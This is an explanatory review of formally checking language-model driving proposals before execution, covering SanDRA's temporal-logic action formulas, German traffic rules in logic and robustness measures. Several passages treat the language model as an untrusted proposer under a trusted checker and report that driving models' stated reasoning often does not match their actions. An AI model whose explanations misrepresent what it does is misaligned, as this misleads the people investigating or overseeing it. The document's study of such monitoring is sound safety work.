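# Formally checking a language model's driving decisions before they are carried out

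## Why a language model's driving decisions are checked before they are carried out

An automated car must repeatedly decide what to do next, such as hold its speed, brake or change lanes. Engineers used to write that part of the software by hand or train a dedicated neural network for it. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. These models have broad knowledge, including of situations that are rare in driving data, but predicting text this way does not guarantee that the resulting decision is safe or lawful. One way to address this is formal checking, in which a separate program determines mathematically whether the car can follow the model's suggestion for the next few seconds without hitting anyone or breaking a traffic rule, and allows only suggestions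 that pass.

The *ego vehicle* is the automated car whose decisions are being checked. A *proposal* is what the language model suggests the ego vehicle do next, and the *checker* is the software layer that accepts or rejects the proposal before the car acts on it. The checker tests the proposal over a *horizon*, usually the next few seconds. The test is against a *specification*, a precise statement of what must hold during that time, such as "the car stays in its lane and always keeps a safe distance".

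### Language models as drivers

In the first systems of this kind, software described the scene in text and a language model replied with a decision. A vision-language model also takes camera images, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) also produces the movement commands. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a VLA: a visual encoder that turns images into numerical features, a language model that combines those features with the instruction, and an action decoder that turns the result into commands. Most VLAs are trained to imitate expert demonstrations. Imitation training alone includes no separate penalty for a collision or a traffic offence, although some developers add a second stage of training with rewards.

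Proposals come in several forms. The table follows the overview in *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), and the details of three examples come from *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Form of proposal | Example | What the model hands over |
|---|---|---|
| High-level action | DiLu | A manoeuvre such as "slower" or "left lane" |
| Waypoints | EMMA | A planned path, computed directly from camera images |
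| Controller settings | VLM-MPC | A desired speed, a following gap and weights for a conventional controller |
| Program | DrPlanner | Code to repair a conventional motion planner |
| Control signals | DriveGPT4 | Low-level vehicle commands, with an explanation in text |

The form of the model's decision determines what the checker has to compute. A list of waypoints describes a single path, so the checker tests whether that path is safe. The word "decelerate" covers countless paths, so the checker must determine whether at least one of them is safe. That is a harder computation, but it leaves the exact numbers to software that handles them well. Yang and colleagues have their model choose labels such as "wet" or "snow" because language models handle categories more reliably than precise values. *MindVLA-U1* (2026) similarly notes that a model writing waypoints as text can describe a rough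 position, while physical control needs exact coordinates.

### What goes wrong

The most obvious way a model can fail is to get the scene wrong. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) divides these errors into invented objects, missed objects and wrong counts. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, looked for invented and missed objects in three driving VLAs. They built simulated scenes with one critical feature each (a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign) and compared the model's written reasoning with what was there. With a pedestrian in the lane, the reasoning of one model, ORION, contained invented objects 50 to 72% of the time, depending on the distance. When the pedestrian was 10 to 20 metres away, ORION mentioned the pedestrian only 25% of the time. Within 10 metres of a red light,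 it gave the right colour in 54% of the cases where it mentioned the light. Two versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo invented objects less often, 17 to 21% of the time in the same pedestrian scenes. Both were trained on real footage, so testing them in a simulator probably worsened their results.

The same experiments show that a model's stated reasoning affects its driving inconsistently, so a wrong sentence does not always produce a wrong movement. The researchers took a passage of ORION's reasoning that had made the car brake and fed it back with the words in random order. The predicted path shortened by 0.43 metres, compared with 0.44 for the original passage. Alpamayo v1.5 did respond to meaning. When the researchers inserted the false statement that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, though it stopped every time without the statement. A stopped car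 filling the lane was conspicuous enough that the false statement had no effect. The link between reasoning and movement looks even weaker for steering. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that, in two Alpamayo models, a stated intention to go left or right carried almost no information about which side the path ended on. The explanation is therefore poor evidence about the manoeuvre, and a checker has to examine the manoeuvre itself.

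A planner can make a poor decision even with a clear view of the road, because it may rely little on the camera images. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier tests in which planners barely changed their output when the camera images were severely corrupted but reacted strongly to changes in the car's reported speed.

A language model also has no built-in account of how a car moves. Lin and colleagues ran DiLu, a language-model driver from 2024, on a simulated four-lane motorway. In one run it failed to connect the ego vehicle's braking with the distance to the car in front, and hit that car from behind at the eighth step. Models that write out waypoints sometimes produce paths that no car could physically follow. DiLu is old by the standards of this field, so the crash illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how often current models have it.

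A language model making driving decisions applies traffic law implicitly, if at all. In *DriveCombo*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models multiple-choice questions about driving scenes, based on the traffic codes of five countries. The best model, GPT-5 pro, answered 86.9% correctly when a single rule applied, 69.8% when it had to combine a fixed rule, such as a speed limit, with a rule about other road users, and 44.2% when one rule required what another forbade and it had to decide which took priority. Thirty human drivers scored above 98% on a sample of the same questions. Replacing the images with written descriptions raised GPT-5 pro's score on the conflicting rules only to 47.4%, which suggests that the difficulty lies mostly in weighing the rules rather than in seeing the scene.

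All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Training on traffic rules also helps. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026), automatic feedback on rule compliance during training raised the pass rate on a set of encoded rules from 92.9% to 97.6%. The remaining failure rate, roughly one in forty, is still high for a car that makes thousands of decisions an hour.

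Finally, a good answer can come too late. Lin and colleagues measured an average response time of 5.56 seconds for GPT-4o, accessed over the internet, and 0.67 seconds for a small Qwen3 model on a local computer. At 7.7 metres per second, an ordinary speed in town, a car travels about 43 metres while waiting for GPT-4o and 5 metres while waiting for Qwen3. Newer general-purpose models are also slow. In *DrivingBench* (2026), models drove a real Toyota Corolla that could keep moving while they computed. The median time to issue a motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. Even with Astra, the car typically travelled about 4 metres between capturing the last image and accepting the command.

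Delay is a weaker argument against models built for driving. *FlashDrive* (2026) cuts Alpamayo 1.5's time per decision from 717 to 151 milliseconds, and *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 48 milliseconds for its own model. These figures are hard to compare across papers. The second paper reports 34 milliseconds for an older model, SimLingo, while *AutoMoT* (2026) reports 430. Many published driving scores also don't reflect delays, because tests on recorded drives don't penalize slow answers, as *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) points out.

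### An untrusted proposer and a trusted checker

Better models may reduce each of these failures, but a checker is used because safety should not depend on those improvements. The language model is treated as untrusted and can propose any action, while a much simpler program determines what the car may do.

This arrangement predates language-model drivers. In *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles*, Stahl, Eicher and colleagues (2020) designed a layer named the Supervisor for an autonomous race car. It sits between the planner and the controller, cannot be bypassed, and tests every planned path against a list of requirements. These cover more than collisions, because a collision-free path can still demand more grip than the tyres have. The test does not depend on how the planner produced the path, so the requirements stay the same even if the planner is a neural network that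 nobody can interpret, or if it changes with every update. The Supervisor must be simple and predictable enough for engineers to verify. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, the whole system can then gain approval even though the planner could not do so alone.

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same split to a robot controlled by a language model. A safety layer computes the region the robot could reach by following the model's plan. If that region touches an obstacle, the layer tries to adjust the plan, and if that fails, the robot returns to its previous safe plan. The obstacles are stationary, which makes the task much easier than driving in traffic.

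Some driving systems use a second language model to check the first. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) objects that a model that can produce an unsafe plan can also produce a justification for it, and that its approval is not backed by a proof. Other monitors examine the driving model's internal activity or, like the one in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), compare the model's path with its own description of the manoeuvre. These monitors can reveal a malfunction, but a path that matches its description can still lead into another car.

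A checker that judges only the language model's output has the drawback of needing its own information about the road, which it takes from the car's perception software. An object that exists only in the language model's answer therefore does no harm at this stage, but the checker also misses any object that the perception software misses. Stahl and colleagues assume correct perception. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which places a rule-based verifier between a driving model's proposals and their execution, notes that a missed road user can let a bad proposal through and that a falsely detected one can trigger an unnecessary recovery manoeuvre.

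Engineers call this online verification because it happens while the car is driving. The alternative is to prove at design time that the whole system behaves correctly in every situation it could meet. Such a proof would be worth more, but Stahl and colleagues argue that modern driving software is too large and complex for it, and that frequent updates or continued learning can change the system after it has been verified. Online verification checks only whether one proposal is safe for the next few seconds, given where everyone is now. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, this check took 0.033 seconds on average, a small fraction of the time the language model took to make its proposals.

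Each check's result holds only up to its time horizon, so the checker has to run again at every decision, and at some point it may find that none of the available decisions passes. Someone must still verify the checker itself at design time, though it is a far smaller program than the language model.

### One pass through the pipeline

Lin and colleagues use one case to show the whole sequence in their framework, SanDRA. The ego vehicle is approaching a junction with traffic lights in a German town. It is travelling at 7.7 metres per second (28 km/h) and already slowing down, with another car ahead and a second lane to its right. The user has told it to "drive faster".

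Software first turns the scene into a written description: the road, the ego vehicle's own motion, the other road users with their positions and speeds, and the actions that the lanes allow. A move to the left is not among them, because there is no lane there. GPT-4o receives the description and returns three proposals, best first. Each is an action pair, one lengthwise action combined with one sideways action:

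1. accelerate and move to the right lane;
2. keep the current speed and move to the right lane;
3. decelerate and stay in the lane.

SanDRA then translates each pair into a logical formula, which is either true or false of any path the car might take. It can add traffic rules in the same notation, and the action and rules together form the specification. It also needs a prediction of where other road users will be during the horizon, which here is 2.5 seconds, divided into steps of 0.1 seconds.

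For the first proposal, the checker computes the region that the ego vehicle could reach at each step while accelerating and moving right without a collision. The region shrinks with each step and vanishes 2.4 seconds ahead because the predicted position of the car in front covers all of it, so the checker rejects the proposal. The second proposal fails for a similar reason. The third leaves room at every step, even under a more cautious prediction that covers every movement the other road users could make within stated limits.

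Whether the ego vehicle may carry out the third proposal depends on the specification. If it only requires the vehicle to avoid a collision, the proposal passes, and a conventional planner picks a path inside the computed region. The researchers then added three German traffic rules: keep a safe distance, do not brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limit. Under these rules the third proposal failed as well, because the vehicle was already going too fast to secure a safe distance from the car ahead without braking abruptly. With no proposal left, the vehicle braked to a standstill, using a fallback manoeuvre that the software computes in parallel. It also uses this fallback when the language model does not answer in time. None of the three rules concerns the traffic light, and the checker takes a red light into account only if the specification includes a rule about it.

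## Turning the model's answer into a statement that can be checked

A checker can only test a statement that is definitely true or false of a given path. "Decelerate and stay in the lane" is too vague because it doesn't specify how hard the car must brake, for how long, or whether a wheel may cross the line. Lin and colleagues settled these questions in advance for SanDRA by writing one formula for each action. The language model chooses from this fixed set of actions, and the software looks up the matching formulas.

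### From the scene to a ranked list

SanDRA's prompt describes the scene in text, without camera images. Software builds this description from template sentences. The template for another car gives its lane, direction, distance, speed, orientation, steering angle and acceleration. It can also include the time to collision, the number of seconds until the two cars would meet if neither changed speed. Relations such as "left" or "same direction" come from the lane map, so the model does not have to infer them from coordinates.

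The instructions tell the model to observe the scene, reason step by step in ordinary language, and return a fixed number of action pairs, ranked from best to worst. They also include any command from the user and the most recently chosen pairs.

SanDRA has four lengthwise actions (KEEP, ACCELERATE, DECELERATE and STOP) and three sideways ones (FOLLOW-LANE, LEFT-LANE and RIGHT-LANE), which makes twelve pairs. Before querying the model, the software removes actions that the situation rules out. If the ego vehicle has no adjacent lane, FOLLOW-LANE is the only sideways action left. At the German junction described earlier, only LEFT-LANE was impossible, so eight pairs remained.

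The answer must also follow a schema, a machine-readable description of the expected output, which here is a sequence of action pairs. Each action name has exactly one formula, so a program can translate the answer by looking up each name in a table, without interpreting free-form sentences. If the language model wrote the formulas itself, the system would need some way to verify that they matched its driving decision. The disadvantage of a fixed list is that it covers few actions. It has no entry for creeping forward to see past a parked van, or for letting a particular cyclist go first.

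### "Always" and "eventually"

The formulas use *linear temporal logic over finite traces*, or LTLf, a notation for statements about a sequence that ends. A *trace* is the list of states the car passes through, from step 0 (the present) to step h (the end of the horizon). The building blocks are predicates, yes-or-no conditions on a single state, such as "the acceleration is above 0.2 m/s²". The signs ¬ ("not") and ∧ ("and") combine them, and from these one can also construct "or" and "if … then". Two operators refer to time:

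- Gφ, "always φ", is true at a step if φ holds at that step and at every later step up to h.
- Fφ, "eventually φ", is true at a step if φ holds at that step or at some later step up to h.

A path satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The table gives the seven formulas, where *a* is the ego vehicle's acceleration in m/s². The numbers are the thresholds Lin and colleagues used in their experiments, and a user can change them.

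| Action | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | G(−0.2 ≤ a ≤ 0.2) | The speed stays almost constant at every step |
| ACCELERATE | G(a > 0.2) | The car speeds up at every step |
| DECELERATE | G(a < −0.2) | The car brakes at every step |
| STOP | FG(in_standstill) | The car eventually stands still and stays that way |
| FOLLOW-LANE | G(in_lane(current lane)) | The car is always in its current lane |
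| LEFT-LANE | FG(in_lane(left lane)) | The car eventually stays in the lane to its left |
| RIGHT-LANE | FG(in_lane(right lane)) | The car eventually stays in the lane to its right |

The software translates a pair by joining its two formulas with ∧. For example, ACCELERATE with FOLLOW-LANE becomes G(a > 0.2) ∧ G(in_lane(current lane)). Traffic rules written in the same logic can be added the same way. Lin and colleagues also used the seven formulas to label what human drivers did in recorded traffic.

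### What the formulas let through

Some of these formulas require less than their names suggest. On an infinite trace, FGφ ("eventually always φ") means that φ holds forever from some step on, but on a finite trace it means only that φ holds at the last step. If φ holds at the last step, "always φ" is true there because no later step exists, so "eventually always φ" is true at step 0. Conversely, if φ holds from some step on, it also holds at the last step.

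STOP therefore means that the car has stopped, to within 0.1 m/s, by the end of the horizon. It may speed up first and brake late, as long as it has stopped by the last step. The formula is also impossible to satisfy at higher speeds. Lin and colleagues assume a maximum braking of 6 m/s², which can slow the car by 15 m/s (54 km/h) in the 2.5 seconds of the junction example, but by only 6 m/s (22 km/h) in one second, the default horizon in their tests on recorded traffic. With the one-second horizon, a car going noticeably faster than 6 m/s would fail the check for STOP even on an empty road.

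The lane formulas depend on the predicate in_lane, which is true if any part of the car's outline overlaps the lane. A car that straddles a line is in both lanes. FOLLOW-LANE is satisfied as long as one corner of the car stays in the original lane, and LEFT-LANE is satisfied if one corner is in the left lane at the last step. A path that drifts onto the line between these lanes and ends there therefore satisfies both formulas.

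This looseness matters most over short horizons. A car 1.8 metres wide, driving straight along the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, can move 2 metres sideways in one second at 4 m/s², the maximum sideways acceleration in the experiments. It needs to move 0.85 metres to touch the neighbouring lane and 2.65 metres to leave its own. The checker can therefore approve a lane change over a period too short to complete one. But under a stricter definition, a car already halfway across a line would fail FOLLOW-LANE at step 0.

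The acceleration formulas can be too strict. Each must hold at every step, so a path that brakes for a second and then holds its speed satisfies none of the three. A car moving slower than 0.5 m/s also cannot satisfy DECELERATE, because braking at more than 0.2 m/s² would stop it before the 2.5-second horizon ends.

None of this lets a predicted collision through, because the checker excludes them at every step for every action. But with the loose formulas, the car may not do what the model proposed. For example, LEFT-LANE can pass with a path that only just crosses the line, and a later decision may complete the lane change or abandon it. The strict formulas can make the checker reject a sensible manoeuvre.

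### Tests on recorded city traffic

Lin and colleagues tested the model's choices on 800 scenarios from MONA, a collection of vehicle paths recorded in city traffic. In each scenario they picked a vehicle at random, removed it from the recording and had the language model decide what that vehicle should do from its starting position. The evaluation was open-loop, meaning that the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the model decided.

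The researchers used two measures. *Safe@k* is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the model's first *k* action pairs passes the check. *Top-k accuracy* is the share in which the first *k* pairs include what the recorded driver did.

With GPT-4o, safe@3 averaged 99.8% over three driving styles: no command, "driving aggressively" and "driving cautiously". The cautious command gave the highest safe@1 and safe@3 scores and the choices closest to those of the recorded drivers.

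The 99.8% is less impressive than it looks. The horizon was one second (25 steps of 0.04 seconds), and the specification contained no traffic rules, because human drivers in such recordings often break them. The recorded driver presumably avoided a collision, so almost every scenario should contain at least one safe pair, and the model had three attempts to name one. Extending the horizon to two seconds did not lower safe@k. Lin and colleagues found that short horizons often left no time for a lane change, which fits the arithmetic above, since the example car moves only 0.3 metres sideways in 0.4 seconds, the shortest horizon they tried.

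The next table groups the pooled results by what the recorded driver did.

| Recorded action | Safe@1 | Safe@3 | Top-1 | Top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 90.8% | 98.8% | 51.8% | 85.0% |
| ACCELERATE | 85.5% | 97.9% | 11.0% | 35.4% |
| DECELERATE | 92.0% | 99.0% | 25.0% | 68.2% |
| FOLLOW-LANE | 90.5% | 98.8% | 40.4% | 74.9% |
| LEFT-LANE | 83.9% | 98.2% | 1.8% | 33.9% |
| RIGHT-LANE | 74.3% | 97.1% | 0.0% | 20.0% |

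Almost all the drivers stayed in their lane, so the FOLLOW-LANE row is close to the overall result, in which the model's first choice matched the driver's about 40% of the time. Always answering "KEEP, FOLLOW-LANE" would have matched more than half the time. Each lane-change row covers at most about eight scenarios, and STOP has no row because no recorded driver stopped within the horizon. Several actions can be reasonable in the same situation, so a mismatch does not make the model's choice wrong. Lin and colleagues attribute the low agreement to GPT-4o's lack of training on structured driving data and to the text format, which human drivers don't use to make decisions.

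The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and a local Qwen3 model by training them further on recordings of motorway traffic. Both models then exceeded 99% on safe@1 and matched human drivers much more often in the city scenarios. Part of this improvement may come simply from learning that drivers usually keep their speed and lane. Each training example lists the driver's action pair first and fills the remaining places with random feasible pairs, so the model cannot learn from these examples which alternative is second best. SanDRA relies on that order when the first proposal fails.

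When Lin and colleagues added descriptions of three traffic rules to the prompt, the first proposal was safe slightly more often, but agreement with human drivers did not noticeably change. They concluded that the rules belong in the verification step and left them out of the standard prompt, although they included them for their simulated motorway drives.

### Run times and what the model adds

The language model takes up most of the decision time. Qwen3 took 0.67 seconds to answer, about twenty times as long as the average verification, and GPT-4o was far slower. It is unclear how large the timed Qwen3 model was, because the paper calls it Qwen3-8B (about 8 billion parameters) when describing the finetuning and Qwen3-0.8B when reporting run times.

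Lin and colleagues also timed a version that checked all twelve pairs in random order without using a language model. This took longer than checking the model's three suggestions but less time than getting those suggestions from the model. The checker could therefore have a full list of the safe pairs ready before the model answered.

The language model is thus not needed to find a safe action, but it can help rank the safe ones using things the formulas leave out, such as the weather or a passenger's wish to hurry. The MONA tests provide little evidence of how good that ranking is. Safe@k measures whether a choice is safe, which the checker can establish by itself, and top-k accuracy measures similarity to drivers who mostly carried on as before.

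The checker examines only the pairs on the model's short list, so the ego vehicle can use its fallback manoeuvre even when a safe alternative exists. Checking the remaining pairs would avoid this and take little extra time.

*Steins; Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) uses a different kind of checkable answer to cope with slow replies from the model. The model chooses among several simulated futures a few seconds ahead. Its reply must follow a fixed template that includes an action, a period of validity, a fallback action and conditions for using the plan. For example, the conditions might require a gap ahead of at least 12 metres and end the plan if the time to collision drops below 2 seconds. A parser rejects replies that do not fit the template, and a fast supervisor tests the conditions at every step while the car follows the plan.

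In simulated motorway traffic, with plans valid for one second, GPT-5.4 mini lagged about 3.1 seconds behind. Plans valid for four seconds removed the lag, and the average speed fell from 73 to 69 km/h. No run ended in a collision, but there were only ten short runs per setting, so the 95% confidence interval for the collision-free rate extends down to 72%. The guarantee is also weaker than SanDRA's, because the supervisor tests whether the conditions hold now, while SanDRA's checker tests whether a safe path exists for the whole horizon.

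### Checking the action but not the reasoning

SanDRA prompts the model to write out its reasoning before it names the action pairs, but the checker uses only the pairs. If the model wrote that the road was empty and then proposed to decelerate, the checker would test only the deceleration. Qiu and Schotten's model attaches a short label to explain its choice, but the supervisor's decisions do not depend on the label either.

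A good reason for this design is that driving models' words are only loosely connected to their movements, as described earlier. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) examined MindDrive, a vision-language-action model that produces both a decision in words and a path. A fixed rule classified each three-second path as stopping if the final speed was below 0.5 m/s, as slowing or accelerating if the speed changed by more than 1 m/s, and otherwise as keeping speed. The stated decision differed from the planned path in 83.5% of frames. Many of these mismatches are probably mild, such as "keep" against "accelerate", but in 19.8% of frames the two differed on whether to slow down or stop at all.

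A separate test on recorded frames used an expert driver's behaviour as the reference. When MindDrive's stated decision and its path conflicted, the decision was wrong in 71% of cases and the path in 13%. A checker that tested the stated decision would therefore be testing the less reliable output, which the car often does not follow.

Zhang and colleagues then trained their own model to make its paths match its decisions. The mismatch fell to 1.8% on a ten-route subset of the benchmark, but this training does not guarantee a match. In SanDRA, the planner can choose a path only from the region computed for the verified formula, so the path matches the decision to the extent that the formula captures that decision.

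The car's motion over the following seconds can still differ from the stated decision. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it did so in 52.4% of frames because the model replanned before completing each plan. SanDRA also replans, making a new decision every 0.2 seconds in its motorway simulation, so the car may carry out only the beginning of a manoeuvre that the checker approved as a whole.

Even when a model's words match its path, the words may not have produced the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* found that AutoVLA's path, unlike those of the two Alpamayo models, usually ends on the side stated in its text, as it did in 187 of 202 scenes. However, rewriting AutoVLA's stated decision changed its path less than deleting the reasoning altogether. The path seems to depend much more on whether some text is present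 than on its content.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in ORION. Its stated intentions matched its actions better than those of the two Alpamayo models did, even though shuffling the words of its reasoning had made almost no difference. Replacing the reasoning with the repeated word "depicts" shortened the predicted path by 0.85 metres, almost twice as much as the original passage did.

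They describe a trade-off between the two designs. If the reasoning steers the car, a false statement can cause a crash, as it did with Alpamayo 1.5. If it does not, false statements do less harm, but the explanation is useless to anyone investigating an accident. Checking the action reduces the danger in both cases but does not make the explanation any more reliable.

In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) tried the opposite design, using the model's statements as the basis of the check. A vision-language model fills in a fact sheet with entries such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line and the gap to the car ahead. A separate planner proposes paths, and a fixed rule removes any that contradict the sheet, such as one that crosses the stop line at a red light. An engineer can trace every intervention to a particular statement.

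Many of those statements were wrong. On a set of difficult scenes, the check changed the path in 1,221 frames, and the stated fact matched the simulator in only 40% of them. The driving score rose from 41.2 to 43.6, but it is uncertain whether the facts produced that gain. The score was 2.0 points above a control that changed the same frames without using any facts, and the 95% interval, from −0.1 to 4.2, includes zero. When the researchers supplied exact facts from maps and annotations, the advantage over the corresponding control was 3.6 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.6.

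Better facts could make this design useful, but its safety depends on how accurately the model reports the scene, because a hazard missing from the fact sheet triggers no intervention. In separate accuracy tests on real scenes, the model reported a clear road in 20% of the cases that required a stop and missed about a third of the red lights.

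## Writing traffic rules in logic

Lin and colleagues could choose their own definition of "decelerate", but legislators and courts decide what a traffic rule means. In *No More Traffic Tickets* (2025), Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues criticize automated vehicle software for leaving most traffic rules implicit and scattered across many components. They want developers to state the rules explicitly in one place and use formal methods to ensure that the car follows them.

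### From a legal sentence to a formula

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a four-step procedure. Germany's safe-distance rule shows how it works.

The first step is to choose a legal provision. Section 4(1) of the StVO, the German road traffic regulation, requires drivers to keep a distance that is generally large enough for them to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The statute gives no figure for this distance, so the researchers also drew on court decisions, advice from lawyers and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws.

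The second step is to make the vague words concrete, still in ordinary language, so that lawyers can check the result without knowing any logic. Maierhofer and colleagues take "large enough" to mean that the ego vehicle can avoid hitting any vehicle ahead in its lane, even if one or more of them stop suddenly. As an exception, if another car cuts in and takes up the gap, the ego vehicle has a fixed time, 3 seconds in their tests, to restore the distance.

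The third step is to define the predicates. For example, in_same_lane is true if the two vehicles share a lane, and in_front_of compares one vehicle's rear bumper with the other's front bumper. The predicate keeps_safe_distance is true if the gap exceeds a calculated distance, d_safe. Other rules can reuse these predicates.

The last step is to combine them in a temporal formula. Lin and colleagues give a short version, in which the arrow means "if … then":

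G(precedes(leader, ego) → keeps_safe_distance(ego, leader))

This rule is labeled R_G1. Maierhofer and colleagues' version adds to the "if" part the condition that no cut-in began during the last 3 seconds. They write it in *metric temporal logic* (MTL), which can set time limits and refer to the past. Software can convert such rules to LTLf, the logic that SanDRA uses.

The cut-in exception is important because "always" includes the present. If another car has just cut in front of the ego vehicle, the short formula is already false at step 0, and no future path can make it true. The checker would reject every proposal, including one to slow down and restore the gap. The word "generally" in the statute lets courts recognize other exceptions, but the formula contains only those its writers included.

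### Calculating the safe distance

The value of d_safe follows from stopping distances. A car that brakes steadily at *b* m/s² from speed *v* travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The ego vehicle also travels v·t_d at unchanged speed during its reaction time, t_d. The car ahead, the leader, has speed v_L and braking b_L, so it travels v_L²/(2b_L). The gap has to cover the difference:

d_safe = v·t_d + v²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L)

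This formula compares only the points where the two cars stop, so it could miss a collision while both are moving. That cannot happen if the leader can brake harder than the ego vehicle, as Maierhofer and colleagues assume. In that case, once the gap starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped.

As an illustration, suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The ego vehicle reacts in 0.4 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², and the leader brakes at 10 m/s². The ego vehicle travels 8 metres while reacting and 33.3 metres while braking, and the leader stops after 20 metres. The required distance is 8 + 33.3 − 20 = 21.3 metres. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

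| Change | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 21.3 m |
| Leader brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 10 | 16.3 m |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 6 | 13.0 m |
| Ego vehicle reacts in 1 second instead of 0.4 | 33.3 m |

Section 4(1) doesn't specify any of these numbers, but whether a car breaks the rule depends on them. For example, a car following at 15 metres breaks the rule if engineers assume it can brake at 6 m/s², but not if they assume 8 m/s². In their tests, Maierhofer and colleagues assumed braking of 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the leader, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. With those values, the required distance at 72 km/h is only about 7 metres.

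The required distance also depends heavily on the difference in speed between the cars. In the first example, it falls from 21.3 to 10.9 metres if the ego vehicle slows to 17 m/s while the leader continues at 20 m/s. A few seconds of mild braking can therefore be enough for the ego vehicle to comply with the rule again after another car cuts in.

### Abrupt braking and speed limits

Section 4(1) also restricts braking, so a second rule, R_G2, states that the ego vehicle must not brake abruptly without reason. Maierhofer and colleagues set the threshold for abrupt braking at 2 m/s². With no vehicle ahead, the threshold applies to the ego vehicle's own braking. When the ego vehicle is following another, the threshold applies to how much harder it brakes than the vehicle ahead, so it may match that vehicle's emergency stop. It may brake even harder if it is already closer than the safe distance.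 The predicate refers only to other vehicles, so a deer on the road would not count as a reason.

Lin and colleagues write rule R_G2 as G(brakes_abruptly → braking_justification). They count braking as justified only when the ego vehicle carries out its fallback manoeuvre. As long as this rule is in the specification, no proposal that requires abrupt braking can pass the check.

The third general rule, R_G3, covers speed and joins four conditions with ∧:

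- the ego vehicle obeys the posted limit of every lane it occupies;
- it obeys any limit for its type of vehicle, such as 80 km/h for lorries;
- it can stop within the distance it can see;
- it can slow down for a lower limit ahead without braking abruptly.

The posted limit is easy to formalize once the software knows it. The condition on visible distance, like d_safe, depends on assumptions about braking.

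### How often drivers break the formalized rules

Maierhofer and colleagues present nine rules for driving on motorways, four general and five specific to motorways. They tested eight of them on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways.

| Rule | Requirement | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|---|
| R_G1 | Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| R_G2 | Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.93% |
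| R_G3 | Obey the speed limits | 77.92% |
| R_G4 | Do not impede traffic by driving slowly | 99.79% |
| R_I1 | Do not stop, except in congestion or behind a stationary vehicle | 100% |
| R_I2 | Do not drive faster than traffic to the left, with exceptions | 99.17% |
| R_I3 | Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| R_I4 | Leave room for emergency vehicles in congestion | 100% |
| R_I5 | Do not move into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead is about to join it | Not tested |
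| | All eight tested rules together | 36.56% |

The violation rates for the individual rules add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so very few vehicles can have broken more than one. This is probably because drivers who speed have a clear road ahead, while those who follow too closely are stuck behind someone slower.

The compliance figures overstate how well drivers follow the rules, because they rest on the short safe distances described above and each recording lasts only several seconds. The rules with perfect scores were barely tested, since nobody in the recordings stopped, reversed or had to form an emergency lane. An automated car that obeys every rule would still drive differently from most of the people around it. Maierhofer and colleagues cite earlier work that found this need not disrupt traffic, because automated vehicles react faster and can follow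 more closely without breaking the distance rule.

In 2022 the group extended its catalogue to urban junctions, adding MTL formulas for right of way and traffic lights, as Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) describe in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*.

### Measuring how far a rule is met or broken

*Robustness* is a number that shows how close a car came to breaking a rule, which a yes-or-no result does not. It is positive if the car satisfies the rule with some margin and negative if the car breaks it. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) defines it for *signal temporal logic* (STL), a relative of MTL in which each predicate is an inequality between numbers.

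For the safe-distance predicate, a natural choice is the actual gap minus d_safe. In the first example above, a gap of 25 metres gives a robustness of +3.7 metres, and a gap of 18 metres gives −3.3. For longer formulas, the standard definition combines the values as follows:

- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of two values;
- "always" takes the smallest value over all steps;
- "eventually" takes the largest.

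A path with margins of 3.7, 1.2 and −0.5 metres at three successive steps therefore has a robustness of −0.5 for "always keep a safe distance".

A planner can use this number to choose the path with the largest margin, and a monitor can use it to warn of a violation before it happens. *μDrive* (2024) reports robustness for a system that intervenes in the decisions of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Two test scenarios had ended in crashes because a vehicle failed to give way at a junction. With the intervention, Apollo gave way, and its robustness on the rules concerned rose significantly. On one part of the green-light rule, robustness fell slightly in some scenarios but stayed above zero, so the car still obeyed the rule.

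The standard definition has two weaknesses. The first is that "always" keeps only the worst step, so a car that follows too closely for half a second gets the same score as one that does so for a minute at the same distance. Halder and colleagues propose a measure that also takes the duration into account. The second weakness is that "and" may compare margins in different units. If one rule has a margin of 2 metres and another a margin of 1 m/s, the smaller number is a poor guide to which rule the car is closer to breaking.

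### What the law leaves open

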